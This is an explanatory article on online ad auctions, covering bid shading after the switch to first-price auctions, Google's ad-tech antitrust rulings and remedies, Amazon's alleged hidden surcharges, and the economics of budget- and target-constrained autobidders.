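The new rule automatically lowered the price an advertiser paid, as the autobidder had done by lowering its bid. Suppose B bids $0.61 for a week while A bids $0.05. Under the old rule, B pays $0.61 a click, so constant rebidding would save it 55 cents a click. Under the new rule, B pays $0.06 without changing its bid. Advertisers with slow software, or none, therefore stopped overpaying when they were late to notice that a rival had dropped out.

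Advertisers still had some reason to adjust their bids, because bidding their full value was not always best under this rule. If A and B both bid their full values, B pays about $0.60 for the top spot but would earn more in second place, so B gains by bidding less than A.

To see whether bidding had become stable, Edelman and Ostrovsky recorded the top ad for ten keywords on Google and Yahoo about every seven minutes from March 23 to April 4, 2005. The top ad changed after a median of 14 minutes on each site. They list almost 46 hours of results for "arthritis" on Google, during which two advertisers alternated in the top spot. One always retook it within about seven minutes, while the other often took hours to respond, so the faster one was on top about 98% of the time. Edelman and Ostrovsky suspect that the faster advertiser used a fast robot.

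The study had data on rankings but not bids, and it acknowledges that the unstable rankings may have a technical cause. It also gives no comparable figures for Overture's first-price auctions, so it shows that rankings remained unstable but not how much the new rule reduced cycling.

### Why display advertising went the other way

In a second-price auction, a publisher may receive only $2 from an advertiser that bid $5. *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (Goke, Weintraub and colleagues, 2021, revised July 2026) describes how publishers and exchanges responded by setting minimum prices and adjusting them in real time. Advertisers began to suspect that exchanges were choosing these minimums after seeing the bids. An honest bid of $5 would then be unsafe, because the exchange could set the minimum at $4.90. First-price auctions removed this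 suspicion because the winner pays what it bid.

Another reason was header bidding, in which a publisher offers the same ad slot to several exchanges at once. Suppose the two highest bids are $5 and $2 on one exchange, and $3 and $2.90 on another. If both use second-price rules, they offer the publisher $2 and $2.90, so the bidder willing to pay $5 loses to one willing to pay $3. An exchange avoids this problem if it offers the publisher its highest bid. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) says that header bidding made bid shading a necessary part of bidding software. In March 2019, Google announced that it would also move to first-price auctions.

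### When a lower bid earns more

Suppose two bidders compete for an impression, and its value to each is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Your rival bids half its value, so its bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5. A bid of b, up to 0.5, beats it with probability 2b. If the impression is worth v to you, your average profit is

2b(v − b)

This is highest when b = v/2, so your best bid is also half your value. The table shows your results when the impression is worth 0.8 to you.

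| Bid | Chance of winning | Profit if you win | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | 40% | 0.60 | 0.24 |

A bidder that lowers its bid from 0.8 to 0.4 loses a fifth of its impressions but goes from no profit to the highest profit available, without limiting its goal.

Volume share can be misleading. Suppose one bidder shades its bids to half its value and the other still bids its full value, as it did under second-price rules. The full-value bidder wins three-quarters of the impressions but earns nothing, while the shader wins a quarter and earns about 0.08 per auction. The shader would earn twice as much if its rival shaded too.

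The same example predicts what should happen to prices after a switch:

| | Average price |
|---|---|
| Second-price, both bid honestly | 0.33 |
| First-price, neither shades | 0.67 |
| First-price, one shades by half | 0.54 |
| First-price, both shade by half | 0.33 |

With two bidders, the price doubles if neither adjusts, then returns to its original level once both have. This result is known as revenue equivalence. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) explains that the standard theorem assumes bidders have independent values and follow equilibrium strategies. A temporary rise in price is therefore a sign that bidders are learning. The size of the rise depends on competition as well as on how many bidders have failed to adjust. With five bidders, the price would rise by only 25% even if nobody lowered their bids.

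### How fast prices settled

Goke and colleagues looked for this temporary rise on an exchange run by Xandr, where groups of publishers switched to first-price auctions on four different dates. For each switch, they compared the price change at those publishers with the change at publishers that had not yet switched. They then repeated the analysis, giving more weight to the publishers and weeks that best matched the switching group before the switch.

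| Switch | Publishers | Price jump, simple comparison | Price jump, weighted comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017, a global company | 160 | 73% | 43% |
| September 2019, European company A | 44 | 34% | 25% |
| April 2020, European company B | 15 | 41% | 25% |
| June 2020, one publisher of company A | 1 | 63% | none detected |

In the 2017 case, prices were still higher when the 60-day analysis ended. The 2019 increase had faded after about 60 days by the simple method and ten weeks by the weighted method. For company B, the increase appears to have faded after about 30 days by the simple method, but prices then rose again before falling back after three months. By the weighted method, it appears to have faded after about 15 weeks. If the increases faded because bidders learned to shade their bids, this took between one and four months. Bidders may have learned faster in the later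 cases because they had practised elsewhere, but the estimates are too inconsistent to be sure.

The 2019 result has another possible explanation. In the month after the switch, company A's publishers sold 43% fewer impressions a day and earned 31% less revenue. If the unsold impressions were the cheaper ones, the average price would have risen even without poor shading. This explanation fits the other switches less well, because most of them did not reduce the number of impressions sold.

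Some bidders adjusted much faster than others. Many advertisers let Xandr's own algorithm set their bids. After the 2017 switch, they paid 39% more per impression at first, but the increase was no longer statistically significant after six days. Other bidders paid 84% more, and their increase lasted for at least 60 days. Xandr had coordinated the change, so it could prepare in advance. Medium-sized bidders had the smallest price increase, although Goke and colleagues had expected the largest bidders to shade their bids best.

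At company B, prices rose 68% for advertisers using Xandr's algorithm and 41% for others. The advertisers using the algorithm also bought 80% fewer impressions, though they had bought only 3.5% of company B's impressions before the switch. Goke and colleagues think the algorithm shaded its bids so heavily that it won only impressions to which it assigned a high value. If so, this is an extreme version of the trade-off in the two-bidder example.

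### Ads that never adjusted

Average prices can't show whether any particular bidder learned to shade its bids. Alcobendas and Zeithammer (2023), in *Slim Shading in Ad Auctions*, examined individual bids on a platform that switched all its auctions at once in early 2019. They followed 11 long-running ads from a month before the switch to three months after it. Their sample included 19 million bids for these ads from four large buying platforms.

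Bidders had no reason to shade before the switch, so their bids then show what an impression was worth. For the period afterward, Alcobendas and Zeithammer inferred the lowest value that could justify each bid. Let x be the value, b the bid, s a possible further reduction, and G the chance of winning at a given bid. A bidder that prefers b to the lower bid b − s must have

G(b)(x − b) > G(b − s)(x − b + s)

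which rearranges to

x > b + s × G(b − s)/(G(b) − G(b − s))

Suppose an advertiser's $1.00 bid wins 20% of the time and a $0.90 bid would win 16%. The higher bid is more profitable only if the impression is worth more than $1.40. If the advertiser bid an average of $1.10 before the switch, it is probably not shading its bids enough.

Bids fell by only about 5% on average. The inferred minimum values were about 30% higher than the values before the switch and showed no downward trend over the three months. Alcobendas and Zeithammer conclude that the bidders shaded too little on 8 of the 11 ads. The average ad cost about 35% more per impression than before, and in the first two months it won more than twice as many impressions.

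The 8-ad result depends partly on the measure of value before the switch. With the highest weekly average instead of the monthly one, five ads were still clearly under-shaded throughout, and two more were clearly under-shaded in over half of the weeks. The ads are also unusual because they ran much longer than most campaigns.

One buying platform handled both the ad with the best shading and one of those with the worst, so it evidently could shade well but did not always do so. Alcobendas and Zeithammer suggest that bidders gave these campaigns too little attention. Their study excluded a bidder affiliated with the platform, so its results don't contradict the finding that Xandr's own algorithm adjusted quickly.

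Lower bids may not always lose share. The best-shaded ad's bids fell by about 30% and its cost per impression by more than 5%, yet it won 3.7 times as many impressions in the first month and 5.7 times as many in the second because it entered far more auctions. An advertiser that pays less for each impression can use the savings to buy more, but the researchers could not see budgets and warn that other changes to the campaign may be responsible.

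Prices across the website returned to normal after about five weeks, even though most of these ads had not adjusted. Other bidders may have shaded their bids more than they needed to, or moved their spending to other sites. Falling prices are therefore weaker evidence of learning than Goke and colleagues suggest.

This is also poor evidence for fast selection. Bidders overpaid for three months while gaining impressions, and neither study reports that any of them went out of business. An advertiser judges a campaign by its sales and may not notice that it could have bought the same ads for less. The firms that adapted changed their algorithms, so inefficient bidding could disappear without those firms losing share.

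### A change that advertisers may not have known about

Publishers told bidders about the switches on Xandr, but the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleges that Amazon made a similar change secretly. According to CBS News' *FTC and 22 states sue Amazon over alleged secret ad surcharge scheme*, Amazon told advertisers that they would pay one cent more than the next-highest bid for a keyword, but usually charged them what they had bid.

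The complaint alleges that Amazon charged advertisers their full bid for 4% of clicks in autumn 2020, 70% in 2022 and 79.1% in 2024, according to PPC Land's *Amazon charged advertisers their full bid 79% of the time, FTC says*. Amazon did this with a soft reserve, a price it calculated after finding what the second-price rule would charge, according to PPC Land's *FTC and 22 states sue Amazon over $20 billion in hidden ad surcharges*. In the usual form of a soft reserve, an advertiser that bids $2 against a rival's $1.20 pays $1.60 if the soft reserve is $1.60, and its full $2 if the soft reserve is above $2.

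According to an internal document quoted in National Law Review's *FTC Says Amazon Promised Advertisers an Auction, Then Set Its Own Price*, many advertisers "set a default high bid" because they trusted the second-price process. If the allegations are true, those advertisers had no obvious reason to start shading their bids.

Amazon disputes this. It says that advertisers respond to results rather than to descriptions of auction rules, and that average winning bids for its sponsored product ads fell by 50% from 2019 to 2025. In the two-bidder example, the average winning bid also falls by 50%, from 0.67 to 0.33, once both bidders shade. But Amazon also ranks ads by relevance, so a lower bid can win without anyone having learned to shade. Even if advertisers did adapt, a decline over six years doesn't show that they adapted quickly. The FTC and 22 states filed the suit only on August 31,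 2026, so no court has yet decided which account is right.

### Estimating the lowest winning bid

Shading software needs to know how the chance of winning changes with the bid. Suppose a thousand impressions are worth $5 to an advertiser, and the software has estimated these chances from past auctions:

| Bid | Chance of winning | Profit if it wins | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 30% | $3 | $0.90 |
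| $3 | 60% | $2 | $1.20 |
| $4 | 75% | $1 | $0.75 |

The best of these bids is $3. (The calculation changes if the advertiser has a budget or a target return.)

The lowest winning bid is just above the highest competing bid or, without serious competition, equal to the publisher's minimum price. A losing bidder often learns only that it lost. Each result still narrows the range, since a bidder that wins at $4 knows $4 was enough and one that loses at $3 knows it had to bid more. From many such results, the software can estimate how the lowest winning bid varies with the website, the time of day and the type of visitor.

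*Learning Concave Bid Shading Strategies in Online Auctions via Measure-valued Proximal Optimization* (2025) treats the highest competing bid as a random variable and learns a distribution over the settings of a shading formula. It takes each impression's estimated value as given, but in practice a separate model has to supply it. If that model's estimates are too high, the advertiser can overpay even with perfect shading.

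Past win rates can also mislead bidders. For example, software might bid $2 mostly for visitors it considers unpromising, and rivals tend to bid little for them too. If those bids won 30% of the time, a $2 bid for a visitor worth $5 might win only 10% of the time, because rivals want that visitor as well. Alcobendas and Zeithammer found this pattern in their data. They argue that bidders need to keep trying different bids for the same kind of impression, not just record which of their usual bids won.

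Such experiments cost money because some test bids will be too high and others will lose valuable impressions. Waisman, Nair and Carrion (2025), in *Online Causal Inference for Advertising in Real-Time Bidding Auctions*, use Thompson sampling to limit this cost. The algorithm chooses each bid roughly in proportion to how likely it is to be the best, given the evidence so far, so it tests widely at first and then concentrates on the bids that perform well. They mainly want to measure how much an ad changes what people buy, and they show that, under certain conditions, an advertiser can calculate this effect from the optimal bid.

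A bidder can also avoid competition instead of predicting it. *Strategic Bid Shading in Real-Time Bidding Auctions in Ad Exchange Using Minority Game Theory* (2025) reports that bidders tend to concentrate on hours with fewer rivals. That may be a deliberate strategy, but a program that only looked for cheap impressions would probably do the same.

The study also notes that aggregate bid data can't show how much bidders shade their bids, because the value behind each bid is private. A low bid may come from a bidder skilled at maximizing profit or from an advertiser that places very little value on the impression. For the same reason, a bidder that sees only its own wins and losses has much less to learn from than a company like Google, which both runs an exchange and bids on it.

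## Google's ad exchange: when the auctioneer also bids

Google has long run the leading exchange for display ads while also bidding on it for its advertisers. In April 2025 Leonie Brinkema, a federal judge in Virginia, ruled in a case brought by the US Department of Justice and 17 states that Google had illegally monopolized parts of the market for advertising technology. Much of the case concerned the rules Google's software used to choose the winner of each ad slot. Those rules could raise an exchange's share even if its bidders were no better than others at judging what an impression was worth.

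### Three roles in one sale

Publishers use Google's ad server, DoubleClick for Publishers (DFP), to decide which ad fills each slot. DFP can choose an ad the publisher sold directly or offer the slot to exchanges. Google's exchange, AdX, runs an auction and charges the publisher 20% of the price. On the buying side, Google Ads (formerly AdWords) bids mainly for smaller advertisers, and Display & Video 360 (DV360) bids for larger ones.

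Google Ads sent most of its bids for space on other companies' websites to AdX, and AdX supplied real-time bids only to publishers that used Google's ad server, DFP. A publisher that wanted Google's many advertisers to compete for its slots therefore needed DFP. About nine in ten publishers used it, so its rules also determined when rival exchanges could sell an ad.

### First look

DFP originally ranked exchanges by the average price each had paid in the past. Under a practice called "first look", it offered the impression to AdX at the top-ranked exchange's average price before calling that exchange.

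Suppose half of a site's visitors are worth $3 per thousand impressions to advertisers and half are worth $1. A rival exchange has been paying an average of $2. AdX's bidders can tell the visitors apart, so they take the $3 visitors at $2 and decline the rest. The rival's bidders might have paid $2.90 for the $3 visitors, but DFP never requests their bids. They get only the $1 visitors, so their average price falls toward $1, which lowers the price AdX has to pay next time.

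The rival could respond by bidding more for every visitor, since a higher average bid would force AdX to pay more. But it would have to raise its average bid above $3 to win back the better visitors, and it would then pay $3 for visitors worth $2 on average. Market makers have a similar problem when faster traders take the profitable trades and leave them the rest.

### Last look

Around 2014, publishers began using header bidding to get around first look. They took the best live bid from other exchanges and entered it in DFP as the price to beat. DFP passed that price to AdX, which could still win the impression by paying slightly more, a practice known as last look.

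Suppose an impression is worth $4.50 to an advertiser on a rival exchange and $3.50 to an advertiser on AdX. The rival's advertiser shades its bid to $3.00. If both had to submit sealed first-price bids, AdX's advertiser might shade its bid to $2.60 and lose. With last look, AdX's advertiser wins at $3.01. The table, which leaves out fees, shows what happens if the rival's advertiser bids more.

| Rival's bid | Winner | Price | Winner's profit |
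|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | AdX's advertiser | $3.01 | $0.49 |
| $3.40 | AdX's advertiser | $3.41 | $0.09 |
| $3.60 | Rival's advertiser | $3.60 | $0.90 |

AdX's advertiser didn't need any skill at shading to get this result, because AdX ran second-price auctions at the time. It could bid its full value of $3.50 and pay only the minimum needed to win. The rival's advertiser had to guess how much to bid. A bid of $3.60 works here, but if the impression had been worth $4.60 to AdX's advertiser, the rival's advertiser could have won only by paying more than its own value.

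### Would bidding higher have helped?

We can work out the rival's best response with the two-bidder example from the previous section, in which each bidder's value is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. When both shaded by half, a bid of b won with probability 2b. Against a bidder with last look, it wins only if the other bidder's value is below b, which has probability b. If the impression is worth v to the rival, its average profit is

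b(v − b)

This is still highest at b = v/2. The rival's best bid is the same as before, but it wins half as often.

| | Rival's share of impressions | Rival's profit per auction | Publisher's revenue per auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed bids, both shade by half | 50% | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Last look, rival bids half its value | 25% | 0.083 | 0.250 |
| Last look, rival bids three-quarters | 37.5% | 0.063 | 0.375 |
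| Last look, rival bids its full value | 50% | 0 | 0.500 |

The rival can win back its lost share by bidding higher, but only by giving up all its profit. An algorithm that only maximizes profit would therefore end up with the smaller share, while one set to win half the impressions at any price up to their value would keep its share and earn nothing.

If the rival bids half its value, the bidder with last look earns 0.292 per auction, compared with 0.167 under sealed bids, a 75% increase due entirely to the last-look rule. The exact result depends on how values are distributed, and the rival's best bid might be higher or lower under other distributions. AdX also had many advertisers competing with one another, which would have pushed some prices above the rival's bid.

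Google argued that last look was a by-product of how publishers had set up header bidding, and that AdX's higher offers earned them more money. In the $3.00 auction, the publisher does get an extra cent. Last look can't reduce publishers' revenue compared with selling only to the rival, as long as the rival's bids stay the same. But in the example, the publisher earns a quarter less than it would if both sides submitted sealed bids, because AdX's advertiser no longer has to risk bidding too much.

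### Variable fees and Bernanke

AdX also gained by varying its fee between impressions, under a program called dynamic revenue share. Suppose an advertiser on AdX bids $5.00 and the publisher has another offer worth $4.10. After the usual 20% fee, AdX could pay the publisher only $4.00, so it would lose the sale. By cutting its fee to 17.8%, it could pay $4.11 and keep 89 cents. Google could recover the difference by charging 22.2% on another $5.00 sale with weaker competition, which would bring its average fee back to 20%.

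A rival exchange could also have cut its fees. But without knowing the price to beat, it would have had to cut them on many impressions it would have won anyway and on others it would still have lost. Google knew that price, so it could limit its discounts to impressions where they changed the winner. The advantage of variable fees therefore came partly from last look.

Bernanke was a program in Google's buying tools. According to the plaintiffs, Google Ads normally entered its two highest bids in AdX's second-price auction, and Bernanke changed both. Suppose two Google advertisers bid $5 and $4 and the best outside bid is $3. The publisher would normally receive $4. If Google lowers its second bid below $3, the publisher receives $3, but Google still charges the winning advertiser $4 and puts the extra dollar in a pool.

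Google can then spend the pool on auctions it would otherwise lose. If its highest-bidding advertiser bids $2.50 and an outside bidder bids $2.80, Google raises its bid to $2.90 and wins. It pays the publisher $2.80, charges the advertiser $2.50 and takes the remaining 30 cents from the pool. If the impression is worth $2.80 to the outside bidder, that bidder can win only by bidding more than $2.90, at a loss.

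The second publisher gains because it gets $2.80 instead of the $2.50 the outsider would have paid under the second-price rule. But the first publisher loses a dollar, which is enough to pay for three such wins. In a separate lawsuit, states led by Texas cited a 2013 Google document that attributed about $230 million of revenue to Bernanke. That suggests the effect was large, although a revenue figure doesn't show how many impressions went to a different bidder. Google acknowledged that the program existed but denied that it was improper.

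### One minimum price for all exchanges

Publishers could defend themselves by setting a higher minimum price, or floor, for AdX than for other exchanges, so that Google's advertisers would have to pay more than a cent above a rival's bid. In 2019, when Google moved to first-price auctions and ended last look, it also introduced unified pricing rules, which stopped publishers using DFP from setting a higher floor for AdX than for its competitors.

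Suppose a publisher has two impressions to sell. Only a Google advertiser wants the first, and its value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $8. Only a rival's advertiser wants the second, and its value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $4. Each advertiser buys at the floor price if the impression is worth at least that much to it. The table shows the publisher's most profitable floors with and without the rule.

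| | Separate floors | One floor |
|---|---|---|
| Floor for Google's advertiser | $4.00 | $2.67 |
| Floor for the rival's advertiser | $2.00 | $2.67 |
| Chance that Google's advertiser buys | 50% | 67% |
| Chance that the rival's advertiser buys | 50% | 33% |
| Publisher's average revenue from both | $3.00 | $2.67 |

The rule moves sales from the rival to Google, although neither has changed its software. It also costs the publisher 11% of its revenue. Google justified the rule by arguing that an impression should have the same minimum price whichever exchange an advertiser used. In the example, Google's advertisers benefit because they pay less and buy more often, but the rival's advertisers face a higher price.

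### What the court and the Commission decided

Brinkema ruled on April 17, 2025 that Google had illegally monopolized the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges, and had illegally tied DFP to AdX. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) explains that the ruling also covered policies that disadvantaged competitors, including first look, last look and the unified pricing rules. These policies strengthened Google's monopoly and allowed it to overcharge publishers.

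The plaintiffs lost on the buying side because they did not prove that advertisers' ad networks formed a separate market. Google spokeswoman Mulholland, quoted in AdExchanger's *Google is found guilty of operating an ad tech monopoly* (2025), said the court had found that the company's advertiser tools and acquisitions did not harm competition. She added that publishers have many options and choose Google's tools because they are "simple, affordable and effective". The court's finding on tying suggests that Google's share does not only reflect publishers selecting the better product, since they could not get AdX's real-time bids with a different ad server.

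The ruling doesn't separate the share Google gained through its rules from the share it gained through quality. A court can find that a practice harmed competition without estimating how much share it moved. That would be hard to estimate here because the practices overlapped and Google's tools also had more advertisers, more data and probably good software.

The European Commission reached a similar conclusion on September 5, 2025 and fined Google €2.95 billion. It found that DFP had favored AdX, for example by giving it the value of the best competing bid in advance, and that Google's buying tools had favored AdX when placing bids. The Commission ordered Google to end these practices and its conflicts of interest, and said its preliminary view was that Google could resolve the conflicts only by selling part of the business. Google said it would appeal. In November it proposed changes that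 did not involve a sale, including letting publishers set different minimum prices for different bidders.

### Remedies without a break-up

In the United States, the plaintiffs also wanted Google to sell AdX. On September 2, 2026, Brinkema rejected the sale in a two-page order. According to PPC Land's *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*, she also rejected two proposals, one to publish the code for DFP's final auction and one that could have led to a later sale of the rest of DFP.

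Her full opinion, unsealed on September 16, instead sets rules for Google's conduct. Digiday's *Can adland realistically reduce its reliance on Google’s vertically integrated ad stack?* lists the main ones:

- Google may not bring back first look or last look, and must drop the unified pricing rules for indirect sales.
- It must make AdX's bids available to rival ad servers on equal terms, and connect AdX to Prebid, the open-source software that many publishers use for header bidding, within about 15 months.
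- It must give publishers data on winning and losing AdX bids, and explain how DFP chose each winner.
- Google Ads may not favor Google's own tools when it bids for space on the open web, or connect directly to DFP.

The ban on last look mainly prevents its return, since Google dropped it in 2019. Opening AdX to other servers could change more, because a publisher could leave DFP without losing Google's advertisers. In Digiday's *Google's ad tech remedies decoded*, advertising executives said that AdX would start losing auctions to competitors and that publishers would earn more. But Alan Chapell, a privacy consultant, expects Google to attach conditions to the access and find new ways to favor itself that the rules don't cover.

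The rules also leave out much of the market. They apply worldwide, but AdExchanger's *The Google Antitrust Remedies Are Too Little, Too Late* points out that they cover only open-web display ads, a category that by Google's definition excludes many privately arranged deals. They don't cover video, audio or connected-TV ads, and the bidding rules apply to Google Ads but not to DV360. Danielle Coffey, who heads a trade group for news publishers, saw one advantage in the decision, since a break-up would have meant years of appeals before publishers got any relief.

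A monitor will check that Google complies, and the rules will last six years instead of the 15 the plaintiffs requested, according to The Indian Express' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds*. Brinkema gave the two sides 30 days from her September 2 order to propose a final judgment. Google said it would appeal the 2025 ruling on its publisher tools. The Justice Department called the outcome a "significant victory", but Koenig (2026) reported in *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* that the department might still appeal the refusal to break Google up.

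## Automated bidding with budgets and return targets

Most advertisers on Google now let an autobidder choose each bid. The budgets and return targets they give it are everyday commercial examples of bounded aims. These limits are easier to study than those of trading programs because the ad platforms publicly explain what each setting does.

### How much advertising autobidders handle

According to Google's *Setting Smarter Search Bids*, more than 80% of Google's advertisers use automated bidding. The figure has no date and counts all advertisers equally, regardless of how much they spend.

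In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), finance chief Susan Li said that Advantage+, a suite of automated campaign tools, was generating revenue at an annual rate of over $75 billion. Meta's total ad revenue that quarter was $59.4 billion, or about $238 billion a year, so Advantage+ accounted for roughly 32% of it. PPC Land's *Meta profit drops 8% to $15.8bn as legal charges hit ad gains* puts the annual rate at $60 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Advantage+ also chooses audiences and where ads appear, so these figures show how much spending advertisers have automated through it, but not how much of that spending has a return target.

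Google's Performance Max campaigns spread one budget across search results, YouTube and other places. They accounted for 62% of Google Shopping ad spending in the last quarter of 2025, according to data reported in Search Engine Land's *Google search ad clicks hit five-year high as Q4 spend rises 13%*.

The budget is probably the most common limit on automated bidding. Adalysis' *What's the most popular Google Ads bid strategy* examined 16,825 search campaigns over three months in 2025. The most popular setting was Maximize Conversions, which seeks as many conversions (purchases, sign-ups or other actions the advertiser wants) as the budget allows. Target CPA, which also sets an average cost per conversion, came second. Most of the Maximize Conversions campaigns had fewer than ten conversions a month, too few for Google's software to work toward a target reliably.

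### As much value as the limits allow

Researchers usually describe an autobidder with both kinds of limit as solving this problem:

maximize total value

subject to: total cost ≤ budget

and: total value ≥ target ratio × total cost

Value is what the impressions are worth to the advertiser, often measured by the sales they are expected to produce. A target CPA of $10 fits the same formula if each conversion counts as $10 of value and the target ratio is 1.

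An autobidder of this kind counts cost only toward its budget and return limits. Unlike a profit maximizer, which would subtract cost from value, it will pay for any extra value those limits permit. *Efficiency of Non-Truthful Auctions in Auto-bidding with Budget Constraints* (2023) calls such autobidders value maximizers.

Suppose an advertiser values three impressions at $10, $6 and $4, and their prices are $4, $6.50 and $6. The budget covers all three. The table shows what the autobidder buys at different target ratios.

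| Target ratio | Impressions bought | Value | Cost | Actual ratio | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | All three | $20 | $16.50 | 1.21 | $3.50 |
| 1.5 | First two | $16 | $10.50 | 1.52 | $5.50 |
| 2 | First only | $10 | $4 | 2.50 | $6 |
| 3 | None | $0 | $0 | n/a | $0 |

With a target of 1.5, the autobidder buys the second impression even though it costs 50 cents more than it is worth, because the first impression exceeds the target by enough to make up for it. The first impression costs $4, so it must provide $6 of value to meet the target, and it provides $10. The extra $4 covers the second impression, which falls $3.75 short of the value the target requires at its price.

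A profit maximizer would buy only the first impression. The bidder with the bounded aim bids higher and wins two impressions, but makes slightly less profit.

The two bidders differ in what they maximize and in whether they have a limit. The value maximizer bids high because of what it maximizes. Its target does restrain it, because without the target it would buy all three impressions. The example shows only that a bidder with a limit can outbid a bidder without one.

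The same table shows that an advertiser who wants profit can get it by setting the target at 2. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (2023) examines whether advertisers can gain by giving an autobidder false limits.

### Why one multiplier is enough

An autobidder may face millions of auctions a day, but in second-price auctions it can solve its bidding problem by multiplying the value of every impression by the same number and bidding the result.

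To get the most value, the autobidder should buy the impressions that cost least per dollar of value and stop when it reaches a limit. In the example, the prices per dollar of value are $0.40, $1.08 and $1.50. A bidder with multiplier m wins whenever

price < m × value

which is the same as winning every impression that costs less than m per dollar of value. The multiplier sets the cut-off, and because the winner pays the highest losing bid, raising it doesn't make the cheaper impressions more expensive. With a multiplier of 1.2, the bids are $12, $7.20 and $4.80, and the autobidder wins the first two impressions for $10.50. With a multiplier of 1, it bids its true values and makes the most profit, but *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) notes that this is typically not the best choice for a bidder with a return target.

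The best multiplier depends on how much each limit is holding the bidder back. Let μ be the extra value that one more dollar of budget would bring, and λ the extra value from letting the campaign fall one dollar short of its return requirement. An impression with value v and price p is worth buying if

v + λ(v − target × p) − μp > 0

Solving for the price gives

p < v × (1 + λ)/(λ × target + μ)

so the multiplier is (1 + λ)/(λ × target + μ). If only the budget matters, λ is zero and the multiplier is 1/μ. An advertiser that could turn another dollar into $2 of value should therefore bid half its value for everything.

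With only a few impressions, one multiplier may not give the best result. Suppose the advertiser above has a $10 budget and no return target. Its best choice is to buy the first and third impressions, which together cost exactly $10 and are worth $14. But any multiplier high enough to win the third also wins the second. This hardly matters with millions of small purchases. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (2024), a survey, credits Aggarwal and colleagues with showing in 2019 that a single multiplier is nearly optimal in auctions where honest bidding is best for a profit maximizer.

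### Pacing

The autobidder can't calculate the right multiplier in the morning because the cost of the afternoon's impressions is still unknown. So it adjusts the multiplier as the day goes on, which is called pacing.

Suppose a campaign has $240 to spend in a day and traffic is steady. Spending evenly would use $10 an hour. By noon the software has spent $150, so it has $90 left for twelve hours, or $7.50 an hour. It lowers the multiplier until spending slows to about that rate. If it had spent only $80 by noon, it would have raised the multiplier.

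The software can handle the return target similarly, by keeping a running surplus. If a campaign with a target of 1.5 has bought $300 of value for $180, it needed only $270, so it has $30 to spare and can buy some impressions with poorer returns. If the surplus turns negative, the software has to be more selective. Sales often come days after the click, so the software relies on predicted values that may be wrong.

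An autobidder with several limits can calculate the highest bid each one allows and submit the lowest of these bids. This satisfies every limit, but *Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (2023) warns that it may produce little value.

Steady spending isn't always best, because more people shop on some days than on others. In *New AI-powered bidding and budgeting innovations in Search and Shopping* (2026), Google announced "demand-led pacing", which spends more on busy days and less on quiet ones while staying within the monthly budget and daily spending limits.

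### When autobidders compete with one another

Because target bidders are willing to overpay, they can win impressions that other advertisers value more. Suppose two advertisers, A and B, each have a target ratio of 1. A values one impression at $10, and nobody else wants it, so A gets it for nothing. B values a second impression at $10, and A values it at 10 cents.

The best outcome gives one impression to each, for a total value of $20. But A has $10 of surplus from its free impression. If it uses a multiplier of 101, it bids $10.10 for the second impression. B bids $10 and loses. Outbidding A would cost B more than the impression is worth to it and break its target. A pays $10 for an impression worth 10 cents to it, but still meets its own target because it gets $10.10 of value for $10 of spending. Neither can get more value by changing its bids, yet the total value is $10.10, about half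 the best possible.

B wins nothing, although it has the same target as A and values the second impression a hundred times as much. A wins that impression because it can buy value cheaply elsewhere. A profit maximizer in A's position would have bid 10 cents, and B would have won the impression.

The price of anarchy is the ratio of the best possible total value to the total value in the worst equilibrium. *Non-uniform Bid-scaling and Equilibria for Different Auctions* (2023) cites the 2019 result that this ratio is 2 for second-price auctions and others in which a profit maximizer should bid its true value. In these auctions, competition among target bidders can therefore reduce total value by up to half of the best possible total.

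To see why half is the limit, take any equilibrium in which all bidders have a target ratio of 1. Some impressions go to the advertiser who values them most, so they produce their full value. The others go to somebody else. In each of those auctions, the advertiser who valued the impression most bid at least its value, because buying below value can only help it meet its target. The winner therefore paid at least that much. So the total paid is at least as large as the value these impressions would have produced in the right hands. But bidders who meet a target of 1 can't pay more in total than the value they receive. It follows that

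best possible value ≤ value received + amount paid ≤ 2 × value received

With higher targets, the same argument works if we first divide each advertiser's values by its target.

This is a worst case, not an estimate of typical losses. The result also assumes that every autobidder has found its best response to all the others. *Non-uniform Bid-scaling and Equilibria for Different Auctions* points out that finding these responses, or an equilibrium, may take more computation than is feasible.

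A platform that knows advertisers' values can reduce the possible loss. *Towards Efficient Auctions in an Auto-bidding World* (2021) proposes adding a boost to the bids of advertisers who value an impression more. If c measures the strength of the boosts, the auction guarantees at least

(c + 1)/(c + 2)

of the best possible value. With no boost, this is one-half. It rises to two-thirds when c is 1 and four-fifths when c is 3.

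The payment rule also affects the outcome. In a first-price auction, a bidder with a single multiplier pays that multiple of its value for each impression it wins. A can't use a multiplier above 1 and still meet a target of 1, so it bids 10 cents for the second impression and B wins. According to the 2024 survey, first-price auctions with return targets and single multipliers always reach the best possible total.

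This guarantee depends on bidders using a single multiplier, which is a poor strategy in a first-price auction. In the three-impression example, the advertiser with a target of 1.5 could bid only two-thirds of each value, so it would win just the first impression and pay $6.67. If it instead set each bid separately, it could bid slightly above its rival on the first two impressions and buy both for about $10.50, as before. Once bidders do this, the worst case is again half the best possible value.

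Budgets can make the worst case much worse. According to the survey, the total in a first-price auction with n bidders can fall to 1/n of the best possible when bidders have both budgets and return targets. The bound returns to one-half if no single impression is worth more than an advertiser's whole budget. That condition should nearly always hold for display ads, which cost a fraction of a cent each.

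### Do tighter limits lose impressions?

In theory, an advertiser that tightens a limit already affecting its bidding wins fewer impressions, as the first table shows. Most of the practical evidence comes from Google, which sells the ads and has an interest in looser limits.

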